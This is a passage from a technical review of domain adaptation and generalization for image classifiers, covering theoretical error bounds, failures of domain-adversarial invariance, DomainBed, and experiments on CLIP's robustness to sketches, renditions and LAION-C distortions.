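$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(P_S,P_T)+\lambda^*,\qquad \lambda^*=\min_{h'\in\mathcal H}\bigl[\varepsilon_S(h')+\varepsilon_T(h')\bigr].$$

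The source error is easy to measure. The divergence is like the one behind the domain discriminator, except that each permitted discriminator is built from two classifiers in H and outputs 1 wherever they disagree. Unlabelled images are enough to estimate it. The joint error λ* is the sum of the source and target errors of h*, the single classifier for which that sum is lowest.

The error rate of h on the target is at most the error rate of h* there plus the share of target images on which h and h* disagree. That share can exceed their disagreement rate on the source by at most half the divergence. Their disagreement rate on the source is at most the sum of their error rates there. Combining these three inequalities gives the bound.

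If the source error is 5%, half the divergence is 10 points and λ* is 4%, the target error is at most 19%. If λ* is 60%, the target error is only guaranteed to be at most 75%. Domain-adversarial training reduces the source error and an estimate of the divergence. Computing λ* requires target labels, and a developer who had enough of them could train on them directly.

λ* is fixed for the original set of classifiers, H, but Johansson and colleagues point out that the bound has to apply to classifiers that read only the learned features. These are a subset of H, so their divergence is the same or smaller and their joint error, λ*, is the same or larger. Training can therefore reduce the source error and the divergence while increasing λ*, which can't be measured without labels from the new domain.

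### Aligned features and a target error of 100%

Zhao and colleagues construct a case where this happens completely. Each image is a single number x, drawn evenly from −1 to 0 in the source and from 1 to 2 in the target. The class is 1 for numbers between −0.5 and 1.5 and 0 for all others, so one simple rule is right in both domains and λ* is 0. The feature network then adds 1 to every source number and subtracts 1 from every target number:

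| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Range of x | −1 to 0 | 1 to 2 |
| Class 1 | x above −0.5 | x below 1.5 |
| Feature z | x + 1 | x − 1 |
| Range of z | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Class 1 in terms of z | z above 0.5 | z below 0.5 |

The features have exactly the same distribution in both domains, so no discriminator can beat chance. But each feature value z belongs to opposite classes in the two domains. Any classifier that uses z therefore misclassifies each value in exactly one domain, so its two error rates add up to 100%. A classifier with no source errors gets every target image wrong. The joint error λ* has risen from 0 to 1, so the theorem still holds, but its bound no longer limits the target error.

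A better feature network for the same data maps each target number x to 2 − x. The features again run evenly from 0 to 1, and class 1 lies above 0.5 in both domains. Both networks have zero source error and zero divergence, so the training objective rates them equally, even though one leads to every target example being misclassified and the other to every one being classified correctly. In practice, training doesn't arrive at one of these solutions at random, and images of the same class may well tend to get similar features, but the objective does not ensure it.

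### Unequal class proportions

Even a well-chosen alignment fails if the classes occur in different proportions. For two classes, Zhao and colleagues prove that

$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T\ \ge\ \tfrac12\Bigl(d_{\mathrm{JS}}(P_S(Y),P_T(Y))-d_{\mathrm{JS}}(P_S(Z),P_T(Z))\Bigr)^2$$

whenever the labels differ between the domains at least as much as the features do. Here d_JS is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence between two distributions, computed with logarithms to base 2, and runs from 0 to 1.

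If dogs make up half of the photographs and 80% of the sketches, the squared distance between the label distributions is 0.073. With perfectly invariant features, the error rates on photographs and sketches must add up to at least 3.7%. If dogs make up 10% of one domain and 90% of the other, the minimum total rises to 27%.

These figures understate the error. With invariant features, the errors in the two domains must add up to at least the difference in the share of dogs, which is 30% in the first case and 80% in the second. The formula is useful mainly because it also covers features that are only partly invariant. It shows that reducing the remaining difference between the domains raises the lower bound on the total error.

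Zhao and colleagues tested for the effect by running domain-adversarial training on three digit datasets, MNIST, USPS and SVHN, whose class proportions differ. In four pairings of source and target, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations, then gradually declined while source accuracy kept rising. The decline fits the theorem, but these runs do not show whether it came from unequal class proportions or from mismatched classes, as in the interval example.

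### Lost information and overlap

Johansson and colleagues give a second counterexample, which can be adapted to pictures. Suppose every dog is brown and every cat grey in the photographs, while every dog is grey and every cat brown in the sketches, with equal numbers of dogs and cats in both domains. Colour then has the same distribution in both domains, as does shape, and either feature is enough to classify the photographs perfectly. A classifier that learns to use shape will also label every sketch correctly, but one that learns to use colour will label every sketch wrongly. A representation that keeps only colour has therefore lost the shape information it needed. No method could determine which feature to use from the labelled photographs and unlabelled sketches without a further assumption, such as a reason to trust shape.

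The example is hard because the photographs contain no grey dogs, so the domains do not overlap. Johansson and colleagues consider invariance too strict when the source contains every kind of target image, even if in different proportions. For example, if the same dog and cat pictures occur in both domains but dogs make up 50% of the source and 80% of the target, a developer can weight each dog picture by 1.6 and each cat picture by 0.4 in training. This makes the source match the target without changing any features.

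Measures of distance between distributions can fail to show whether the source covers the target. Johansson and colleagues compare two artificial problems, one where the source covers the target fully and one where part of the target lies outside it. The distance is smaller in the second problem. They propose measuring how much of the target falls where source examples are scarce, which gives 0 for the first problem and 0.33 for the second.

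### What changes when nobody has seen the target

A developer pursuing the goal that Yin and colleagues stated has no target images. The discriminator can then compare only the training domains with one another, and even the divergence in the Ben-David bound is unknown. Existing guarantees restrict the new domain in different ways.

One can assume that the new domain is a mixture of known ones. *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022) describes earlier theory in which an adversary picks each new domain, but only from such mixtures. A classifier's error on a mixture is a weighted average of its errors on the parts, so it never exceeds the highest of those errors. If the known domains are photographs and paintings, this bound covers a collection of 30% photographs and 70% paintings, but it gives no guarantee for sketches.

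Shui and colleagues assume instead that the new domain is close to some training domain. They average the error over classes, so that class proportions don't matter, and prove that

$$\mathrm{err}_{\text{new}}\le\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t+\kappa+\alpha\,\epsilon .$$

Here, within each class, κ is the largest remaining difference between the T training domains' features, and ε is the distance between the new domain's images and those of the nearest training domain. The quantity α measures how strongly the representation can separate two images. All three lie between 0 and 1. With an average training error of 5%, κ = 0.02, α = 1 and ε = 0.1, the error in the new domain is at most 17%.

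The bound is not very informative for a change of style. If no picture could be both a photograph and a sketch, ε is 1. For a network without random noise in its features, α is also 1 unless the representation is constant, so the right-hand side is at least 100%. Shui and colleagues avoid α = 1 in the theory by adding noise to the representation, and in practice they penalize features that change a lot when the image changes slightly.

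Salaudeen and Koyejo's method trains a second representation, alongside the main one, for whatever is specific to a domain. They prove that the main representation recovers all the stable causes of the label if it is predictor-invariant, it is independent of the second one within each class and domain, and the two together keep all the information about the label. The proof assumes that the same causal graph, in which the stable features cause the label, generated every domain, including the unseen one. In image classification, the label often causes the features instead, as with the retina photographs that Wang and Veitch discuss.

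### DomainBed and ordinary training

By 2020, many papers had reported methods that beat empirical risk minimization (ERM), which is ordinary training on the pooled data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, suspected that these comparisons were unfair because the papers used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings. They built DomainBed, a shared benchmark with seven datasets, nine algorithms and three rules for choosing settings, and found that carefully implemented ERM matched the state of the art across all the datasets. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) concludes from DomainBed that the earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation rather than better algorithms.

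Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call an algorithm incomplete if it lacks a rule for choosing its settings. The example of the dogs and cats shows why that rule matters when training for invariance. On held-out images from the two training domains, the colour classifier is right 85% of the time and the shape classifier 75%. A developer who chooses λ by accuracy on those images will set it near zero and end up with ordinary training. Choosing λ by accuracy on target images would avoid this, but then the target domain would no longer be unseen.

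DomainBed does not fully keep the test domain unseen. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of the task does not address pretrained weights. When photographs are the held-out domain, a network that starts from ImageNet weights has already learned from over a million of them.

Another possible reason for the weak results is that many algorithms reach invariance on the training domains but not on unseen ones, as Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022) found in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*. On the wildlife, tumour and birdsong tasks of Gao and colleagues, training against a domain discriminator did slightly worse than training without augmentation.

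### Do the benchmarks reward invariance?

A tie with ERM is informative only if a more invariant classifier would have scored higher on the test. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most benchmarks don't meet this condition. Suppose shape predicts the label correctly for 75% of images in every domain, and colour does so for 90% of training images. If colour is still correct for 80% of images in the test domain, a classifier that uses colour scores higher than one that uses shape. The shape classifier scores higher only if colour falls below 75%. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* states a similar condition, that the misleading correlation must reverse or become sufficiently weak in the test domain.

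Salaudeen and colleagues derive a way to recognize unsuitable tests. If relying on misleading cues raises ordinary accuracy but lowers accuracy in the new domain, networks with higher ordinary accuracy should not reliably do better there. On most of the benchmarks they examined, networks with higher ordinary accuracy do perform better in the new domain, following the straight-line pattern that Taori and colleagues used to define effective robustness. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* reports that these benchmarks included datasets from DomainBed and from WILDS, a collection of real-world shifts.

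Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that the straight line can result from pooling different kinds of images. The line therefore need not mean that misleading cues seldom reverse in the shifts researchers have collected, or that ordinary training is good enough. If colour predicts the correct label for 80% of a test set, the colour classifier beats the shape classifier by 80% to 75% overall but scores 0% on the other 20%. The researchers searched common benchmarks and found coherent subsets where higher ordinary accuracy does not go with higher accuracy on the subset. Because they were looking for such failures, their results show that the failures exist but not how often a user would meet them.

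Direct methods have a mixed record on tests where the cue shifts strongly. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) compares several on ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour misleads the classifier. The table shows accuracy in the new domain, averaged over five runs. Adv-Color is an adversarial method that targets colour, and the last row gives the accuracy of a network that receives grey images.

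| Method | 500 training images | 2,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.0% | 90.0% |
| IRM | 72.0% | 91.0% |
| Adv-Color | 74.5% | 91.5% |
| Grey images | 82.0% | 93.0% |

IRM beats ERM by three points with 500 images, which is little more than the variation between runs, and by one point with 2,000. Removing the colour helps more than either method, but this requires knowing that colour is the misleading cue. According to the paper, such methods are likely to have more trouble when the shift is subtle and involves many features, as in DomainBed.

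*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) tests adaptation methods with very few unlabelled target images, on datasets that include Waterbirds, where backgrounds are misleading, and CelebA, which contains faces. Some of the methods did worse than ERM. The paper attributes the weakness of domain-adversarial training to its matching of marginal distributions, which can align backgrounds instead of birds. The paper's own method does not match marginal distributions, and its reported gains over ERM are 38.9% on Waterbirds and 49.5% on CelebA, so large improvements on these tests are possible without marginal invariance.

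### An experiment with photographs and paintings

Most comparisons of this kind test on a new style or place. *What Can Style Transfer and Paintings Do For Model Robustness?* (Lin, van Zuijlen and colleagues, 2020) tested whether enforced invariance helps against corruptions. The study used two datasets that contain both photographs and paintings, PACS and the team's own Materials, which covers ten materials such as wood and glass. The team trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on photographs alone, on photographs and paintings, or on both with a domain discriminator used to make their features similar. The table gives accuracy on photographs with the 15 standard corruptions, averaged over the four corruption groups and then for each group.

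| Dataset and training | Average | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materials, photographs only | 54.7% | 43.7% | 58.8% | 55.3% | 61.2% |
| Materials, both, enforced invariance | 56.0% | 47.0% | 59.6% | 54.5% | 62.9% |
| Materials, both, unrestricted | 57.9% | 49.8% | 61.0% | 56.7% | 64.2% |
| PACS, photographs only | 76.2% | 62.6% | 72.8% | 83.2% | 86.3% |
| PACS, both, enforced invariance | 77.4% | 68.9% | 72.6% | 84.1% | 84.2% |
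| PACS, both, unrestricted | 79.0% | 68.0% | 74.7% | 86.3% | 86.9% |

Adding paintings to the training data improved the results, but enforcing invariance removed more than half of the average gain. On three of the eight group scores, the network with enforced invariance did worse than the one trained only on photographs. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the loss of features that are useful in photographs but rare in paintings, which the network has to discard so that the discriminator can't tell the two apart, but they did not measure which features were lost.

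Unrestricted training with half as many photographs and half as many paintings outperformed enforced invariance with the full set, reaching 56.3% on Materials and 79.4% on PACS. The number of images therefore does not explain its advantage.

The test favours features specific to photographs, because every test image is a corrupted photograph and photographs were among the training domains. A test on sketches might have given a different result. The experiment does show that invariance across photographs and paintings can reduce robustness to the listed corruptions.

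### Matching the features of clean and distorted copies

Every corrupted image has a clean partner, so training can compare each pair directly instead of comparing distributions. This rules out the swaps that defeat domain-adversarial training. Alexis and colleagues, who train a separate network for each distortion, do this by distillation. If g₀ is the frozen network that receives the clean image x (the teacher) and g is the copy that receives the distorted image t(x) (the student), the main part of the loss is

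$$\bigl\lVert g(t(x))-g_0(x)\bigr\rVert_2^2 .$$

Two further parts of the loss match the student's patch features and attention weights to the teacher's. The attention weights determine how much each patch contributes to the final vector. Because the teacher doesn't change, the student cannot lower the loss by making all its features constant.

After this stage, Alexis and colleagues trained the student further on labelled distorted images. They compared it with a network that started from the same point but had only the labelled training, and with an earlier contrastive method, which pulls a distorted image's features towards those of its clean copy and pushes them away from those of other images. The table shows accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes.

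| Distortion | Labelled training only | Contrastive | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of pixels missing | 82.9% | 86.3% | 85.4% |
| 90% of pixels missing | 78.3% | 83.9% | 81.9% |
| Noise, moderate | 87.5% | 83.0% | 88.8% |
| Noise, strong | 82.6% | 77.5% | 84.6% |
| Blur, moderate | 87.5% | 84.7% | 89.1% |
| Blur, strong | 80.1% | 78.7% | 83.9% |

Distillation beat labelled training alone by 1.3 to 3.9 points. Matching only the final vector produced at least 70% of that gain in the three strongest settings. The comparison with the contrastive method is harder to interpret because that method used a different architecture and started from CLIP, which was trained on far more images.

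The gain was larger on some other datasets. On tissue slides with 90% of the pixels missing, the distilled network reached 76.0%, compared with 56.2% for labelled training alone. But the network had first trained on labelled slides with the same distortion, so neither the slides nor the distortion was new to it.

Matching pairs therefore works for distortions the developer can reproduce. To use the same loss for sketches, a developer would need a photograph that matches each sketch in content, and nobody can collect pairs for a domain they didn't foresee.

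## Have models trained on web-scale data learned invariant features or seen more domains?

The methods so far change the training images or add a term to the loss. Another option is to collect so many images that few test domains are new. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, an image network and a text network that output vectors of the same length. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million images with text from the web. The contrastive loss moves each image's vector towards the vector of its own caption and away from those of other captions.

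To classify an image x, a developer writes a caption such as "a photo of a dog" for every class c, computes its vector w_c, and picks the class whose vector points most nearly in the same direction as the image's vector g(x):

$$\hat y=\arg\max_c\ \frac{g(x)\cdot w_c}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert w_c\rVert}.$$

Researchers call this zero-shot classification, because it needs no labelled examples of the classes.

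CLIP did far better under distribution shift than earlier networks. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) lists a version of CLIP that correctly classifies 63.4% of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 42.3% of ImageNet-Sketch. The plain ResNet-50 correctly classifies 76% of the photographs but only 24% of the sketches. CLIP may have learned features that work for both photographs and sketches, or its training set may have contained many sketches. Either could explain its accuracy on sketches.

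### The training images matter more than the captions

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tests five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, their distribution, the captions used in training, the captions used for classification, and the contrastive loss. Earlier work had ruled out the number of images, because training on a random subset lowers accuracy but doesn't change effective robustness, which is the accuracy under shift beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts.

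To isolate the effect of training captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr. They trained a CLIP model on the photographs with this text, and an ordinary classifier on the same photographs with class labels. Both had about the same effective robustness, well below that of OpenAI's models. This CLIP model classified only 31.5% of ordinary test images correctly, so captions might still matter at a larger scale. But giving it OpenAI's trained text network raised its accuracy without raising its effective robustness.

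They also ran the reverse experiment, on 15 million Flickr images for which CLIP training does produce robustness. They first trained an image network without any text, by pulling together the vectors of two augmented copies of each image, and then trained it to classify the 1.7 million images whose title or description contained the name of exactly one class. Its accuracy was 35.7% on ordinary images and averaged 18.8% under shift, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP, and its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's.

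Tests did not support the other two possible causes either. Changing the captions used for classification raised effective robustness only when it lowered accuracy, as mixing in random guesses would. Contrastive methods trained on ImageNet alone had little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the training images accounts for nearly all of CLIP's advantage. But web images differ from ImageNet both in having more varied photographs and in including drawings, paintings and cartoons.

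### Removing images similar to the test set

OpenAI has not released CLIP's training images, but researchers can inspect LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million web images with captions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch have near-duplicates in LAION-400M, while 0.04% have them in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION classified 69% of the duplicated sketches correctly, but only 35% of those with no similar counterpart.

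To measure how much such images help, they removed them and trained CLIP again. They defined the similarity s of two images as the cosine between their vectors in an existing CLIP model. For each test image t, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and removed every LAION image x that was more similar than that:

$$s(t,x)>\max_{x'\in\text{ImageNet}}s(t,x').$$

If the closest ImageNet photograph to a test sketch of a tortoise has a similarity of 0.6, for instance, every LAION image with a similarity to that sketch above 0.6 must be removed. The remaining LAION images are no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet's are.

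Mayilvahanan and colleagues applied this rule to LAION-200M, a version of the collection without duplicates, to which they had added ImageNet's training images. The rule removed 8.3 million images, and CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would probably reach about 14%. Close matches therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage. But the researchers point out that their rule leaves many sketches in the training set, such as sketches of other animals when the test image shows a dog.

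### Removing drawings and paintings altogether

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), published a year later by an overlapping team, removed the whole domain from the training data. The team labelled 19,000 LAION images and 12,000 test images by hand. They called an image natural if it kept fine textures, a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified, and ambiguous if it mixed the two or fitted neither. They trained classifiers on some of these labels and accepted only confident decisions, which had a precision of 98% on held-out images. Applying the classifiers to LAION-200M produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million. The team also cleaned the test sets, several of which contained images from the wrong domain.

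The table shows the accuracy of CLIP models trained from scratch on 57 million images each. The renditions come from seven test sets, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

| Training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |

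Without renditions in training, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on them. Adding renditions to the same natural images restored the accuracy, as the second row shows. This counts against the explanation that the strict filter, which also discarded many natural images, left a collection too uniform to learn from. The true loss may be even larger, because at a precision of 98%, about a million images in LAION-Natural may not be natural, and some of those could be renditions.

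Training on more natural images did not improve relative accuracy on renditions. On most rendition test sets, models trained on natural images were about 40% as accurate as models trained on random samples, across training sets of 4 to 57 million images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the same at larger scales, but did not test this.

The loss occurred only on renditions. On new photographs, such as those in ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, the model trained on natural images had as much effective robustness as one trained on LAION-200M. Varied photographs from the web therefore make a network more robust to new places and viewpoints, but the experiment does not show how many of those places and viewpoints were in the training set.

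### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

The 2023 experiment suggested that CLIP generalizes well to sketches, but the 2024 experiment suggested that it does not. The domain classifiers' results explain the difference, because the 2024 team also ran the classifiers on the 2023 team's training set, which had been filtered to remove images similar to six ImageNet test sets.

| Training set | Images | Renditions, at least | Renditions, less strict estimate |
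|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| LAION-200M | 200 million | 7.9% | 13.9% |
| LAION-200M after the 2023 removal | 187 million | 6.4% | 11.8% |

About three quarters of the clearly identified renditions remained in the training set. The 2023 model had therefore trained without close matches to the test sketches, but with at least 11 million other renditions. The two results are compatible because CLIP can recognize a sketch unlike any in its training set if it has trained on many renditions of other things. This is real generalization, but within a domain the network has seen, while Yin and colleagues' goal concerns unseen domains.

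### Training on chosen mixtures of domains

The 2024 experiment removed all renditions together, so it cannot show whether training on paintings and clip art would have prepared the network for sketches. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this on a smaller scale in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*. They combined the captioned ImageNet photographs of Fang and colleagues with DomainNet, which has 345 classes in six styles: photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and "quickdraw" doodles. They made several training mixtures from these images, all roughly the same size. On each mixture, they trained a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image network three times, then tested it on 15 classes in one style.

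| Training data | Clip art | Infographics | Paintings | Doodles | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 20.3% | 11.8% | 34.1% | 0.8% | 19.5% |
| Plus the four other styles | 27.4% | 13.6% | 33.8% | 4.8% | 30.1% |
| Plus the tested style, other classes only | 27.6% | 12.7% | 34.6% | 1.7% | 28.1% |
| Plus the tested style, tested classes too | 36.6% | 18.8% | 41.8% | 51.5% | 44.3% |

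The second row is the closest to a test on an unseen domain. Training on other styles raised accuracy on sketches from 19.5% to 30.1%. A model that had also trained on sketches of the tested classes reached 44.3%, so the other styles closed 43% of the gap. Some of what CLIP learns from other styles therefore carries over to a new one, but the benefit depends on the style being tested. The share was about as large for clip art, small for infographics, and zero for paintings. When Kempf and colleagues added styles one at a time, clip art and paintings improved accuracy on sketches most, while infographics and doodles had little effect or slightly reduced it. This resembles what Mintun and colleagues found for corruptions, where the benefit depended on how similar the training images were to the test images.

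Adding sketches of the 330 other classes lowered accuracy on the 15 tested classes from 30.1% to 28.1%. Because the network had seen sketches of only those 330 classes, Kempf and colleagues suspected it had learned the shortcut that a sketch always belongs to one of them, which rules out the right answer in the test. When they replaced these sketches with sketches of objects that were not among the possible answers, accuracy rose to 36.9%. The first model had evidently used a picture's style as evidence about its class, which would have been impossible with an invariant representation.

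Kempf and colleagues suggest that the 2023 result of Mayilvahanan and colleagues may have the same source, since LAION still contained sketches of many other things, but they say that this needs further analysis. They also repeated the experiment with 12 million web images in place of the ImageNet photographs. Accuracy on sketches started at 48.3%, and adding the other styles raised it only to 51.2%. They attribute such smaller gains mainly to DomainNet's images making up a smaller share of the larger training set and to the web images being more diverse, since some of them are not photographs.

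### The failure on doodles

When CLIP's training set included doodles of all classes except the 15 tested ones, it correctly classified 50.7% of doodles from the included classes but only 1.7% from the 15 tested classes. It had learned to recognize doodles of particular classes without connecting them to photographs or sketches of the same objects.

Half of the captions named the style, as in "a doodle of a dog", which might have encouraged the network to represent doodles separately from other images. Kempf and colleagues retrained the network with neutral captions such as "an image of a dog". The final vectors of doodles then overlapped much more with those of other styles, but accuracy on the unseen classes was 0.7%. As in Zhao and colleagues' counterexample, two domains can overlap without each class in one overlapping the same class in the other.

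Kempf and colleagues then measured the network's internals in three ways. For the final vectors, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few features from a list of 4,096. They counted how many of a class's most important features were shared between two styles. Models trained on other styles had a higher overlap than models trained only on photographs, by 7.1 percentage points for clip art and 4.1 for sketches. These figures come from the models based on 12 million web images, because the method extracted poor features from the others.

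For the intermediate layers, they used centred kernel alignment (CKA). It starts from a matrix K of the similarities between all pairs of classes in one style, and a matrix L of the same similarities in another style. HSIC is a statistic that measures how far two such matrices agree, and

$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L)=\frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}}.$$

CKA compares only the pattern of similarities within each style. It is high if, for example, lions are close to penguins and far from pizzas in both photographs and doodles. It can therefore be perfect even if every doodle vector is a rotated version of the matching photograph vector, in which case a final classifier fitted to photographs would fail on doodles. A high CKA is thus a weaker condition than any of the definitions of invariance.

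The third measurement compares circuits, the parts of a network that produce a particular answer. For each class in each style, Kempf and colleagues estimated how much setting each neuron to zero would change the class score. They kept the top 10% of neurons in each layer and linked each one to the three earlier neurons that influenced it most. They used a Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel to compare the resulting graphs. The kernel repeatedly relabels each neuron using its own label and those of its neighbours, then counts the labels two graphs share. A score of 1 means the counts match. Doodles averaged 0.218 and the other styles 0.268. Doodles also had the lowest CKA and shared the fewest important neurons.

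Kempf and colleagues conclude that sharing intermediate features and circuits is crucial for generalization. They controlled the training mixtures, so the mixture's effect on accuracy is causal, but they only measured the sharing, so its link to accuracy is correlational. Their circuit evidence also comes mainly from doodles, which look very different from the other images. That difference could by itself cause both the separate circuits and the failure to generalize. Setting neurons to zero shows which ones matter for an answer, but not whether more sharing would improve accuracy on new classes. Testing that would require increasing the sharing directly, without changing the training images, and checking whether accuracy on unseen doodles rises.

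### Distortions designed to be new to web-trained models

Web data undermines corruption benchmarks in the same way. Networks trained on ImageNet had not seen noise and blur in training unless their developers added them. The web, however, is full of grainy, blurred and heavily compressed pictures. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein et al., 2025) reports that searching LAION for the names of ImageNet-C corruptions easily turns up images resembling them. A web-trained model with a good ImageNet-C score may therefore have seen those corruptions in training.

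They built a replacement from six distortions that they expected to be rare even on the web:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of a grid with another photograph of similar average colour.
- Glitched shifts strips of the image sideways and displaces its colour channels.
- Vertical Lines redraws the image as short, bent line segments.
- Geometric Shapes covers it with up to 1,000 squares, circles and stars.
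- Stickers pastes up to 1,200 small patches of other photographs over it.
- Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.

Each distortion has five intensities, and at the highest, either people or a standard vision transformer does no better than chance. The images come from ImageNet's validation set, sorted into 16 broad classes such as dog, boat and chair.

To check that the distortions are new, Li and colleagues computed the Fréchet inception distance (FID) between these images and LAION. It compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of the features of two collections, here computed by a CLIP model:

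$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\bigl(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\bigr).$$

The distance was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. This supports the claim that LAION-C is further from web data, but a stronger distortion also moves the features further, whether or not it is rare. Li and colleagues also cite the lower accuracy of models on LAION-C, but this could be because the distortions are harder rather than unfamiliar. Distortions similar to some of those in LAION-C also appear on the web. The program for Glitched, for example, follows a public tool for making glitch art.

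Low accuracy on distorted images is weak evidence about a network's features if the distortion has destroyed the object. Li and colleagues therefore trained a large CLIP-based vision transformer further on 336,000 images with these distortions. At the highest intensity of Vertical Lines, its accuracy rose from 19.4% to 90.0%, so the images still contained nearly all the necessary information, which the original network had failed to use. At the highest intensity of Stickers, accuracy rose only from 8.1% to 14.3%, because the patches hide about 92% of the object. The network's accuracy before this further training is uncertain for two distortions because the paper's figures conflict. For Geometric Shapes, the paper gives an average of 64.4% in one place, but its results for the five intensities average 12.3%. For Stickers, the figures are 24.6% and 45.4%.

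### Models that outperform people

Li and colleagues tested 58 models and 19 people. Each person saw 600 distorted images for 2.5 seconds each and had two seconds after each image to choose a class. The table gives average accuracy over the five distortion intensities. EVA-G is a large vision transformer, and GPT-4o is a general-purpose OpenAI model that accepts text and images.

| Distortion | EVA-G | GPT-4o | ResNet-50 | Best person | Average person |
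|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 48.8% | 42.8% | 28.0% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Vertical Lines | 53.6% | 45.4% | 18.8% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Glitched | 70.8% | 65.1% | 20.8% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 97.2% | 80.1% | 23.4% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| Geometric Shapes | 81.0% | 54.2% | 21.2% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Stickers | 53.4% | 36.5% | 7.0% | 35.7% | 29.1% |
| All six | 67.5% | 54.1% | 19.9% | 55.2% | 47.0% |

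EVA-G had the highest overall score among the models and beat the best human score by 12 points. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues had found that people outperformed networks on nearly every distortion. Li and colleagues call the change a paradigm shift and take it as evidence that the best models now handle unexpected images better in general.

EVA-G's lead comes entirely from the last three distortions, where it averages 77% and the best people average 47%. On the first three, the best people average 64% and EVA-G 58%. Two of the last three hide parts of the image, and the EVA models learned by filling in hidden parts of training images. Li and colleagues mention this as a possible explanation. The scores of BEiT-v2, another model trained this way, only partly support it. BEiT-v2 scored 43.8% on Stickers, compared with 24.6% for the CLIP-based transformer, which is better overall, but BEiT-v2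 scored only 11.8% on Geometric Shapes. As with augmentation, a distortion can look new and still resemble what the network was trained on.

Models can also score well without recognizing the object. Where stickers cover nearly all of it, a strip of water in the background still makes "boat" more likely. Li and colleagues suspect that models use such clues, and compared the errors of models and people to see whether they work alike. If p_o is the share of images on which two observers are both right or both wrong, and p_e the share expected by chance, their error consistency is

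$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Two observers who are each right 60% of the time would agree on 52% of the images by chance. If they agree on 66%, κ is about 0.29. Between models and people, κ stayed below 0.45, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that models use different strategies from people. But each image had only one human response, so the experiment could not measure how consistent two people would be with each other.

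Comparing a model's accuracy on distorted and undistorted images is a better test of invariance than comparing the model with people. The CLIP-based transformer correctly classified 99.8% of the undistorted images in the 16 classes, but only 51.2% under the Vertical Lines distortion. Further training raised its accuracy on that distortion to 93.6%, but a network with features invariant to it would not have needed that training. The large gains over ResNet-50 show that newer models tolerate far more unfamiliar distortion than those of the ImageNet era. However, the models differ in architecture, size and training method as well as in data, so the benchmark does not show how much of the gain came from web images.

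GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 50.2%, date from 2024, and newer models have since replaced both. Results from the newer models would be harder to interpret, because a model trained on more recent web data may already have seen LAION-C's distortions. The dataset has been public since 2025, although Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on it.
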